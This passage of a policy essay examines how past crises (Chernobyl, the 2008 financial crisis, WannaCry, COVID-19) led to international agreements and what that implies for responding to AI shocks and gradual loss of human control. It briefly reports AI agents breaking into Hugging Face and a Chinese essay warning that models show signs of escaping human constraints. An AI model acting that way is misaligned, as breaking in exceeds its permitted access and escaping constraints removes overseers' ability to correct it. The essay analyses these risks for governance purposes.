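The treaty on early notification took effect on 27 October, six months after the explosion, and the treaty on assistance took effect the following February. The notification treaty now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

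The experts could work this fast partly because much of the text already existed. Between 1981 and 1984 the United States had tried to persuade other countries to negotiate a binding treaty on emergency assistance. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's investigators, explains that many governments thought such a treaty would intrude on their affairs. Countries settled for voluntary guidelines instead. IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) advised neighbouring countries to tell each other about any release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The first article of the 1986 treaty uses the same phrase, and the treaty's list of facts that a country must report closely follows the one in the guidelines.

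People could also judge the Soviet delay against the guidelines. Soviet representatives had attended the 1984 meeting that produced them, and the Soviet Union's later failure to follow them made it hard to argue that voluntary rules were enough.

The treaties also took effect quickly because each needed the consent of only three countries. A treaty with so low a threshold can be in force while binding very few countries. Many more countries signed these two, but the US Senate had still not ratified either when GAO finished its review.

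The treaties also required little. One let each country decide for itself whether a release was significant enough to report, and France and Italy objected that this might allow the same delay again. American officials replied that a numerical threshold would require instant calculations from poor data, which seems a fair point. The nuclear powers kept weapons accidents out of that treaty, though they promised to report them voluntarily. Several states called for a wider duty to notify. IAEA records show that the conference took note of their statements but adopted the text unchanged. The other treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, lets each country decide whether it can provide the help that another requests.

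Neither treaty contains rules for preventing accidents. Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted mandatory safety standards, with inspections to check compliance. The United States, which had campaigned for a binding treaty on assistance, opposed this. GAO found that many other members also considered inspections expensive, impractical and an infringement of sovereignty.

Countries did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear plants until June 1994. Jankowitsch and Flakus describe it in *International convention on nuclear safety* as the first international legal instrument to address the subject directly. It took effect in October 1996, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* classes it as an "incentive convention". Its members report on their own plants and question one another's reports, but the treaty gives no inspector the power to close a plant. Chernobyl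 was only one reason for even this limited treaty. The collapse of the Soviet Union had since left Western governments worried about Soviet-designed reactors across Eastern Europe.

The Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011 gave governments another chance to strengthen the rules. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required countries to design new plants to limit radioactive releases and to pursue the same aim when upgrading old ones. The United States and Russia opposed it. IAEA (2015) records that the members concluded they could not reach consensus on the amendment and adopted a declaration with the same objective. The declaration was not binding. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes Switzerland's top nuclear safety official as saying the initiative had failed for lack of support from the major nuclear-energy countries.

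### The financial crisis of 2007–08

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Leaders of the G20 countries first met as a group two months later, in Washington. In April 2009 they agreed to create the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in place of a smaller forum. In December 2010 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, published new rules called Basel III.

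Basel III made banks rely more on their shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Before the crisis, a bank's common equity, roughly the money its ordinary shareholders have at stake, had to equal at least 2% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The new rules raised this to 7%, including a buffer that a bank can use in bad times.

The committee phased in the capital requirement gradually, from 3.5% in January 2013 to 7% in January 2019, more than ten years after Lehman failed. This was reasonable, since banks that had to raise so much capital in a recession might have stopped lending. But the committee agreed further rules in 2017, and banks in the European Union began to apply most of them only in 2025.

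Neither the Financial Stability Board (FSB) nor Basel III required a treaty. The FSB's charter creates no legal obligations, and Basel III takes effect only when each country writes it into its own rules. Even so, Wilkinson and colleagues list the United States and China among the countries that follow Basel III. It probably changed how banks behave more than the binding nuclear treaties changed how power stations operate, so whether an agreement is legally binding is a poor guide to how much it achieves.

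The institutions that handled the 2008 financial crisis grew out of earlier, smaller crises. Central bankers set up the Basel Committee after the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974. The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers after the Asian financial crisis, and the predecessor of the Financial Stability Board dates from the same year. If AI follows this pattern, an early shock might produce little more than a regular meeting, which governments could use to agree on serious rules after a later shock.

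One of the reforms is especially relevant to slow problems. The FSB publishes an annual list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, based on scores for characteristics such as size and links to other banks. A bank that passes the threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold extra capital. Governments agreed on this system only after a crisis, but it now applies to banks as they become dangerous, without a new crisis each time. A score for dependence on AI could work in the same way if governments could agree on how to calculate it.

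Wilkinson and colleagues also point out that poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little influence over the reforms that followed. An AI agreement between a few powerful governments could likewise protect human control while leaving most of the world's people with no say in how this is done.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began spreading around the world, locking people's files and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England and cost the service £92 million. On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet address that the software checked before it ran. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

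After WannaCry, Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks, but much less changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with helping to clarify which behaviour in cyberspace is unacceptable, such as attacks on hospitals. The timing only weakly supports this. A United Nations group of experts had already agreed voluntary norms in 2015, including one against damaging critical infrastructure. Its successor finished work in June 2017, a month after WannaCry, without agreeing on a report. Countries reaffirmed the norms in 2021.

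Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the poor result to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. That was probably part of the problem, but diplomats did have a forum and a proposal. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" three months before WannaCry. A bigger obstacle may have been that powerful governments wanted to keep hacking one another. WannaCry spread using a tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly built and then lost, while the US and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack itself. Governments that use AI in their own armies and ministries could have similar reasons to avoid strict limits on it.

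### COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Countries have officially recorded more than 7 million deaths, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. Governments mostly improvised their own responses, competed for vaccines and blamed one another. The US Congress had passed eleven laws on the pandemic by autumn 2020, but WHO's members did not agree to start negotiating a new treaty until December 2021.

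WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it is not yet in force because countries can't sign it until they agree on a missing annex. Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return countries would get fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. Once the annex is agreed, 60 countries must ratify the agreement for it to take effect, compared with three for each Chernobyl treaty.

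Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that talks in September 2026 ended without consensus, although the delegations were moving closer. Some delegates saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reports that one of the agreement's architects disagreed that month. Both positions are understandable, because poorer countries have good reason to hold out for a firm promise when they have few other things that vaccine makers need, but richer countries may feel less need to make one as memories of the pandemic fade. The negotiators now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

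Countries were somewhat faster at changing rules they already had. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which WHO declares emergencies, and added a higher alert level for pandemics. The United States rejected the amendments, which took effect in September 2025 for every member that had not opted out.

### How long agreement took

The times below are measured from each crisis's main event. Counting from the first credit problems in 2007 would add about a year to the times for the financial crisis.

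| Crisis | What countries agreed | Legal status | Time to agreement | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Early notification | Binding | 5 months | 6 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Emergency assistance | Binding, but each country decides whether it can help | 5 months | 10 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Safety of nuclear plants | Binding, without inspections | 8 years | 10½ years |
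| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Financial Stability Board | No legal obligations | 7 months | 7 months |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Basel III capital rules | Depends on national rules | 2 years 3 months | 4 to 10 years |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Declaration on nuclear safety | Not binding | 3 years 11 months | No legal effect |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Existing cyber norms reaffirmed | Voluntary | About 4 years | No legal effect |
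| COVID-19, 2020 | Amended health regulations | Binding unless a country opts out | 4 years 4 months | 5 years 8 months |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | Binding once in force | 5 years 4 months | After May 2027 |

After past crises, governments agreed within a year to warn one another, help one another or hold meetings. They took more than two years to agree on rules that changed how banks operate, and eight years to agree on how to run power stations.

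An agreement against gradual disempowerment would mostly resemble the slower kind. It would require companies and ministries to keep paying people for work that AI could do more cheaply, even in years when nothing had gone wrong. Governments could probably agree much sooner to a duty to report serious AI failures to each other, but that would not address the gradual loss of human influence.

### Chatham House's conditions

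Wilkinson and colleagues examined the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 through desk research and interviews with experts, and mention Chernobyl only briefly. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting international rules when it meets four conditions:

- The problem is clear and hard to deny, as when people die, economies suffer or infrastructure fails.
- The harm falls equally on all the major powers, so none of them can shift the blame or claim an advantage.
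- It happens in a field whose experts already command respect.
- That field already has institutions through which countries can coordinate.

On this account, the 2008 crisis led to international action because banks failed in all the major economies at once, specialists understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries were ready to act. By contrast, the origins of COVID-19 were disputed, experts were politicised, and the WHO was weak.

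The conditions are sensible, but three cases are too few to establish them. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and three crises can cover at most three of those combinations. COVID-19 fell short on several conditions at once, so nobody can tell which of them weakened the international response. The researchers also chose their cases to illustrate different kinds of response, which makes the cases better suited to suggesting ideas than to testing them.

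It is also hard to judge beforehand whether an existing institution is good enough. WHO had almost every country as a member, binding regulations and the authority to declare an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues object that it could not enforce anything, but neither could the IAEA in 1986. According to GAO, the IAEA had no regulatory role, a tight budget and an emergency unit of three people. This condition can help explain why a response went well only if the institution's strength is judged separately from the outcome.

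The nuclear cases also raise doubts about whether equal harm matters. Chernobyl led to two binding treaties within months, and the United States signed both on the day they opened, though the fallout was far worse in Europe. Fukushima was just as undeniable, belonged to the same field with respected experts, and was handled by the same agency, but it led to a declaration after almost four years.

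The main difference seems to be what governments had to give up. A promise to report accidents requires little of them until one happens, whereas the Swiss amendment might have required expensive work on old reactors. This also explains why Chernobyl led quickly to rules on notification but slowly to rules on prevention. Basel III was expensive, but governments had just spent enormous sums rescuing banks, and the banks would bear most of the direct cost of the new rules. It seems reasonable to add a fifth condition, that the governments whose consent matters see the remedy as a small burden compared with another crisis. This condition rests on the same handful of cases, and nobody has tested it on others.

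### Crises that changed nothing

Famous crises are a misleading sample because people remember some of them, such as Chernobyl, partly for the treaties that followed. In December 1984, less than 17 months before Chernobyl, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Far more people died at once in Bhopal than at Chernobyl, but the gas did not drift across Europe as Chernobyl's fallout did. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents in 1993, and only about twenty countries have ratified it.

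Suppose 100 serious crises over fifty years led to ten strong international agreements, a success rate of 10%. A researcher who picked four well-known crises might easily find agreements after three of them and conclude that crises usually lead to agreements. Nobody seems to have measured the actual rate, which would require listing crises chosen for their severity and recording what countries agreed within, say, five years of each.

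The closest evidence is about national policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* compared 85 countries over eight years to see whether those with more frequent or more severe disasters improved their policies for reducing disaster risk. In general they did not, even after accounting for income, hazard type and the initial quality of each country's policies. If disasters don't reliably change policy in the country they strike, it would be surprising if they reliably produced treaties. However, an average can hide a few disasters that had large effects, and eight years may be too short for some reforms.

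Some evidence suggests that slow pressure can also lead to treaties. Candau and Gbandi (2023), in *When Climate Change Determines International Agreements*, studied treaties on shared rivers and basins. Comparing 1961–1975 with 1993–2007, they estimate that one degree Celsius of warming raised the likelihood of signing a treaty by 16.6%. Lower rainfall also made treaties more likely, and the effects were larger in the long run.

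This result is probably the most encouraging one for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, because it doesn't depend on a disaster. But countries that share a river have a strong reason to negotiate, since each can see the water falling and knows who is upstream. A government whose citizens are losing influence to AI can't measure the loss as easily, and it may see the change as an advantage over its neighbours or its own citizens.

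### A market crash, an infrastructure failure and a scandal

The four Chatham House conditions, along with the cost of the remedy, give rather different forecasts for three kinds of AI shock.

| | Market crash | Infrastructure failure | Exposed scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear problem | Yes, though AI's part may be disputed | Yes, though the cause may take weeks to find | Often disputed by the government responsible |
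| Equal harm to major powers | Likely if the crash is large | Only if they share suppliers | Unlikely |
| Respected experts | Yes | Yes | Fewer, and more political |
| Existing institutions | Strong | Patchy | Weak |
| Cheap remedy | Fairly | Depends on the remedy | Often not |

A large market crash is the shock most likely to lead to international action. Central bankers already know one another, share a vocabulary and have written rules together for fifty years. The 2010 flash crash led to no binding agreement, but it was brief and largely an American problem. A crash that lasted for months and began with AI models used in thirty countries would be much more like the 2008 financial crisis.

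Whether an infrastructure failure leads to international agreement depends heavily on who is affected. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 largely spared China, where few organisations used the software. American and Chinese firms also tend to rely on different AI models and cloud providers. A failure in one country's systems could therefore leave the other unharmed, and the unharmed country's leaders might see an opportunity instead of a shared danger. An agreement among the customers of one supplier seems more likely than a global one, unless the failure spread through something both countries used, such as open-source software.

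Scandals have produced the least international action. Robodebt, the Dutch benefits affair and Horizon were all domestic, so other governments could treat them as a foreign embarrassment. Those governments might also have been using similar systems themselves, and would not have welcomed an international inquiry.

Unfortunately, ranking the shocks by how much they would reveal about disempowerment would nearly reverse this order. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from WannaCry that narrow technical crises may be easier to coordinate on than broad disruption, because specialists can settle them without much political negotiation. After a market crash, specialists would probably agree on trading limits, capital requirements and better information about which banks use which models. A country could follow all these rules while AI systems made every trade and no one at the banks understood why.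 The scandal would raise the question of whether people should be making the decisions, but it would be the hardest of the shocks to bring to an international meeting.

An infrastructure failure might come closest to combining the two. Suppose a long blackout affected several countries that shared a grid, and investigators found that none of the operators still had staff who could run it by hand. The problem would be technical, visible and shared, and it would also be a loss of human ability. Governments might then agree on something like the 1986 assistance treaty, which requires each country to tell the IAEA what experts and equipment it could send in an emergency. That treaty was modest, and most countries found it easy to accept. But a country that signed a similar treaty for power grids would have to count the people it still had who could run one without AI, and its neighbours would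 notice if there were none.

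## What international bodies could do after an AI shock

If an AI system brought down banks in thirty countries tomorrow, no international body would have the job of declaring an AI emergency. Several could call governments together or help explain the failure, but most are new, and only the Financial Stability Board (FSB) has much experience with crises.

### Who could act today

The United Nations set up two AI bodies in August 2025. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review existing research and publish a summary each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other groups, scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with civilian uses of AI, so neither could examine an event like the Minab strike. The panel may also struggle to influence the United States, which voted against appointing the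 panel's members in February 2026.

The UN also has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which advises the Secretary-General and coordinates the organisation's own work on technology. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that it could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, and it would not need a treaty to do so. The protocols might list whom officials should contact, but they couldn't oblige governments to respond.

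Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models. In 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, formed a network of these institutes. China is not a member. The institutes run joint tests, and some have agreements with AI companies that give them access other public bodies lack, though most of that access depends on the companies' goodwill. The network's new name, adopted in late 2025, refers to measurement, evaluation and science, which suggests that its members see it more as a research forum than an emergency service.

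The FSB is better placed for a financial shock. Central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the United States and China belong to it and already exchange information through it. It can coordinate its members and make recommendations, but the members decide whether to follow them.

The UN Security Council is the only body that could impose duties on every country, and it would first have to determine that there is a threat to international peace. The United States and China can each veto such a decision, so the Council could act this way only if they already agree.

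| Body | Convene governments | Investigate | Declare an emergency | Bind governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No | Only by reviewing existing evidence | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Once a year | No | No | No |
| UN technology office | Informally | No | No | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Its members | If the developer cooperates | No | No |
| FSB | Its members | Financial risks, through its members | No | No |
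| US–China channel | Two governments | No announced role | Either side can send an alert | No |
| UN Security Council | Yes | Yes | If it finds a threat to peace | Yes, unless a permanent member objects |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The channel in the table is only a few months old. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. More than two years then passed without official talks. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given the pace of AI development.

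Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start AI talks again. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first round. In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the US kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Within six days, both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

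That was very fast, and no disaster had forced it. Similarly, governments agreed quickly after Chernobyl to warn one another, because giving a warning requires little of them.

The two governments have said much less about how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, no public statement explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies to set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process". If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, U.S. and Chinese officials might well have disagreed about whether that was serious enough for a call.

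After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which could be very different promises. China's published account records Xi calling for human control of AI but describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

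Of the two leaders' statements, this promise is the most relevant to disempowerment, but it would be easy to keep. A person probably approved the strike on the school in Minab, and an army could comply by employing officers who approve hundreds of targets an hour.

An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, also suggested Chinese interest. It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and raised the possibility of a threat to human survival. The essay makes it safer for Chinese officials to talk about losing control of AI, though it isn't a negotiating position.

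The opposing signs are at least as strong. Trump told the same summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions that week, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect them to test the goodwill between the United States and China.

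So both governments seem willing to exchange warnings and make general statements, but not to accept limits on what they build. One item on the dialogue's agenda might lead further. In a speech before the summit, Bessent said the two sides expected to compare practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As part of that comparison, officials could discuss how many cases one reviewer can handle, which wouldn't require either country to give up a chip or a model.

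### Agreements drafted in advance

A standby agreement is a text that governments prepare before they are ready to adopt it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting several for AI. They think three things have to be in place:

- The core of the text is settled early. Governments agree on its scope, its main duties, its wording and roughly how they would check compliance.
- The rest comes in modules, so that negotiators can pick the parts that suit the crisis and amend them later.
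- Existing institutions can put it into effect, either alone or alongside new ones.

Governments can agree on a draft without promising to sign it, so they can do the technical work in a quiet period and leave arguments about sovereignty and money until there is a reason to settle them.

Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments supported it. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the result as a faster agreement on protecting ozone, which isn't quite right, since HFCs do very little damage to the ozone layer. Governments wanted to reduce them because they are powerful greenhouse gases.

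A bigger problem with the example is that no crisis led to the Kigali Amendment. Governments first proposed covering HFCs in 2009, and one of the main breakthroughs was a 2013 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping to work together on them. Kigali shows that a draft can still be useful after seven years, but not that a shock would persuade anyone to adopt it. The 1985 guidelines on nuclear accidents, which negotiators drew on after Chernobyl, are better evidence for that.

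Two features of the Montreal Protocol would still be worth copying. First, it sets different timetables for different groups of countries. Richer countries began to cut HFCs in 2019, while most developing countries had until 2024 to freeze their use and a few, including India, have until 2028. Second, members can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers without waiting for every country to ratify the change.

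An AI agreement could start with a light duty that governments might accept now, such as reporting how many people could run the national payment system without AI. After a shock, the members could vote to turn the reported number into a required minimum. Some governments would expect this and refuse to join. But even if only forty countries joined, the others would have an existing agreement to sign later.

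### Triggers, institutes and information

Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to agree on "red lines" for unacceptable risks. An AI system that crossed one would trigger a prepared response. These lines are easiest to draw for sudden dangers, such as a model that helps someone design a biological weapon. Disempowerment has no obvious line, but yes-or-no tests could supply a few. One test could be whether a large bank passes its yearly drill without AI, and another could be whether a ministry can name the official responsible for a decision.

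The proposals would give the AI institutes formal roles in a crisis, with funding to carry them out, and build teams of experts who could travel to an incident as WHO's medical teams do. The work would start among allies who already share intelligence. That is probably the quickest way to get a working team, but it would leave out China and most of the countries that use AI without building it. The proposals also include back-channels between governments, and joint investigations so that several countries can announce the cause of a crisis together.

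Companies hold most of the information that investigators would need, so Wilkinson and colleagues ask developers to open emergency lines to governments and to share what they can without giving away secrets. However, developers may be the wrong people to ask about a slow loss of control. A developer can say how its model performed, but the bank or ministry that uses the model knows how often its staff reject the model's advice and whether anyone could still do the work without it.

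### Two papers on preparing for a crisis

Two 2026 papers led by Isaak Mengesha cover different gaps in these preparations. One is about what governments would need to be able to do in an AI crisis, and the other is about whether companies and governments know what each would do.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts from the poor record of planning for the most likely disaster. Influenza topped Britain's list of pandemic risks for years, and the plans failed to anticipate that people without symptoms could spread COVID-19. The paper instead proposes writing many varied scenarios and identifying the abilities that would help in most of them. Each ability pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployed models".

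The scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, give eight combinations for each threat. Raters then judge whether an ability applies in a scenario, whether a government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it works and what harm it might do.

In a pilot, joint international action and mobilising institutions ranked near the top under every rule for choosing priorities except one, which counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed models.

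These numbers are very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and the paper treats the ranking as an illustration. The team also preferred scenarios with clear triggers and tangible harm, because they show when a crisis begins. That choice makes sense for emergency planning but excludes most of gradual disempowerment. One scenario about concentrated power needed none of the rated abilities, and the paper suggests that it may not be an emergency-response problem.

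*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) is about the safety policies that leading AI companies publish. These policies list the test results that would make a company add safeguards or hold back a model. They contain little about what happens if prevention fails, and almost nothing about how one company's response would fit with another's. Mengesha thinks this is because a company that prepares for a shared crisis pays the whole cost while everyone benefits.

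The paper proposes a public registry. An official body would publish scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan of the form "if this happens, we will do that". Companies with good plans might get easier access to public contracts. They could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act.

Suppose ten banks each file a plan for the loss of their AI supplier, and each plan is to hire 200 temporary staff from the same agency, which has only 500. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but together they need 2,000 people. Regulators could use the registry to find this shortfall before a crisis.

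The papers differ somewhat over thresholds. The first points out that arguments about where a threshold lies can block action altogether. The registry depends on thresholds, but lets each organisation choose its own. That seems a reasonable way to avoid such arguments, and it would suit disempowerment, since nobody knows what level of lost control is critical. Both papers are proposals, and no government has yet shown that either method works for AI.

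### What an agreement on human control might contain

Most proposals for an AI emergency focus on stopping the AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to restrict dangerous AI everywhere. They favour eventually using it to halt frontier development worldwide until researchers could justify resuming.

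An off switch for AI, like a kill switch for trading agents, is only useful to people who can manage without the AI. A government that couldn't pay pensions without it would hesitate to switch it off, even in an alarming situation. People who fear a sudden AI takeover therefore have a reason to support protections against gradual disempowerment.

A draft aimed at disempowerment could begin with a duty to keep a human fallback. Once a year, operators of essential services would have to show that their staff could provide a reduced service for three days without AI. If staff could provide the full service, there would be little point in using AI, so a bank that normally processes ten million payments a day might have to process only the 500,000 most urgent, such as wages and hospital bills.

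The draft could then limit which public decisions officials may delegate to AI. Locking someone up, ending a benefit and using emergency powers would each need a named official with enough time to think. If officials in the imaginary benefits ministry had to spend at least 20 minutes on each case, each could decide at most 21 in a seven-hour day, or about 4,600 in a year of 220 working days. A ministry with 100,000 cases a year would therefore need 22 officials, which most governments could afford.

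People would also need a right to contest decisions. Negotiators could borrow wording from the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which calls for people to receive enough information to challenge decisions that AI made or substantially shaped. But, as with lawsuits, people would rarely challenge a system that was nearly always right, so the staff who heard challenges would get little practice.

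Finally, the draft would fix a date for governments to meet after the emergency and decide which measures to keep.

These clauses would protect people's ability to run services and make public decisions. They would do almost nothing for workers who had lost their bargaining power because employers no longer needed them. Governments might address that through taxes or ownership, but these are much harder to settle in a text meant for quick adoption, and countries would disagree about them even in a crisis.

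### An imaginary crash

Suppose that in March 2029 banks and funds in thirty countries use trading agents built on one American company's model. The company releases an update that leads the agents to treat ordinary government bonds as unsafe, so they all sell them.

On the first day, exchanges halt trading within minutes, and central bankers share information through the FSB. By lunchtime engineers have traced the problem to the update and the company has withdrawn it, but several funds have already run out of cash. The company gives the American and British AI institutes access to the faulty version because it has agreements with them. Officials in Washington spend the afternoon discussing whether this counts as an incident under the US–China channel, and send Beijing an alert that evening. Most Chinese banks use a different model, so Chinese officials thank them and monitor the situation.

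**In the first month**, central banks lend heavily and governments guarantee deposits. Investigators find that 12 of the 40 largest banks had too few people who could value bonds without the agents, and that these banks stayed closed for nine days while others reopened after two. This finding matters most for human control, and it comes out only because someone thought to ask. G20 leaders hold an emergency meeting. They will probably ask the FSB for better standards on testing updates unless they have another proposal in front of them. If officials have a draft with a module on human fallback for banks, a few governments can propose it while the nine-day closures are still in the news.

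In the first year, the FSB publishes recommendations, and most members begin writing them into national rules. Twenty countries adopt the fallback module and hold their first drills. The United States stays out but tells its largest banks to do something similar. China supports sharing information but rejects foreign inspections. The UN panel discusses the crash in its annual report. Because people were too slow in March, central banks introduce their own AI system that can freeze any firm's trades within a second. It stops two smaller crashes before Christmas, and nobody at the first-anniversary review meeting wants to turn it off.

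### How a response could make things worse

The most serious objection to using shocks is that governments could respond to a failure of human control by giving up more of it. The central banks' new system is an example. A crisis makes governments want speed, expertise and someone in charge, and AI may seem to offer all of these.

Automated defence is the most likely way for this to happen, because it often works. After Minab, the US military had its targeting software take over more of the checking. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend circuit breakers that activate when a model produces dangerous output, and government powers that take effect automatically under certain conditions. They want courts and transparency rules to limit those powers. But judges and auditors would need to understand what an automatic system had done, and perhaps decide whether to believe another system's explanation.

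Governments may also entrench a few companies. In the 2008 financial crisis, JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Wells Fargo took over Wachovia. American officials supported the mergers because the alternative looked worse, but the mergers left the country with even larger banks. After an AI crisis, ministers would turn to the few developers with enough engineers to help. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that AI companies agree on crisis protocols that take priority over competition. That could save hours, but the same companies could use their position to shape later rules.

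Authority can also become concentrated in governments. An international agreement that gave two presidents control of an off switch might protect humanity from a runaway model but leave most people with less say than before.

Sahoo goes further and treats disempowerment as mainly the result of a habit of chasing visible crises, which leaves slower problems neglected and encourages officials to delegate to AI. In this account, AI systems that compete for attention strengthen the habit by keeping sudden, emotional events in front of officials, who eventually lose the skill to take back the decisions they delegated.

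Sahoo also warns that formal rights to object can backfire. People who see an appeals office and a register of complaints may trust the system and accept more delegation, even though hardly any appeals succeed. This is a fair concern about the right to contest in the draft above, and publishing how many challenges succeed would help address it.

In the model, an institution's capacity to make its own decisions shrinks each year by 8% times the share of decisions it delegates, plus 9% if its staff didn't use that capacity. An institution that delegates everything loses 17% a year, so after ten years it has about 16% left (0.83¹⁰). The simulations cross a point of no return after about 18 years. Appeals procedures and rules on attention delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for prevention delay it to about 38.

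Capacity can't rise in that equation, because it has no term for hiring or training. An institution that delegates nothing and uses all its staff only maintains its current capacity. The decline is therefore close to an assumption of the model, not a result. The paper reports that a full set of reforms leads to recovery, but the equation as published can't produce a recovery. The timing of the point of no return also depends heavily on the chosen rates, and with other plausible rates it comes after anywhere from 8 to 50 years.

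Sahoo offers one piece of historical evidence, an estimate that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and never recovered from the financial crisis. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right because the government spent trillions of dollars in both years. The percentages make sense only as shares of prevention and emergency spending combined, which would be about $175 billion in each year. The result also depends on how one person sorted the budget into those two categories.

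Even if the sorting is sound, the figures show emergency spending crowding out prevention in a period when AI had very little to do with the federal budget. They can't show that AI made the crowding out worse or that officials delegated decisions as a result. The paper is mostly argument, with a little suggestive evidence, but the argument is worth taking seriously because busy institutions might plausibly take each step it describes.

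### Expiry dates and wider participation

The usual reply to this objection is that emergency measures should expire. A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless legislators vote to renew it, so people who want to keep the power have to argue for it again.

In the United States, expiry dates on a surveillance power achieved little while its use was secret, but forced Congress to make a decision once the public knew. The phone-records programme that Edward Snowden exposed relied on a section of the 2001 Patriot Act that was originally due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it repeatedly, with little public argument about bulk collection because few people knew of it. When the section next came up for renewal after the leaks, in June 2015, Congress replaced the programme instead of simply renewing it. The section lapsed in 2020.

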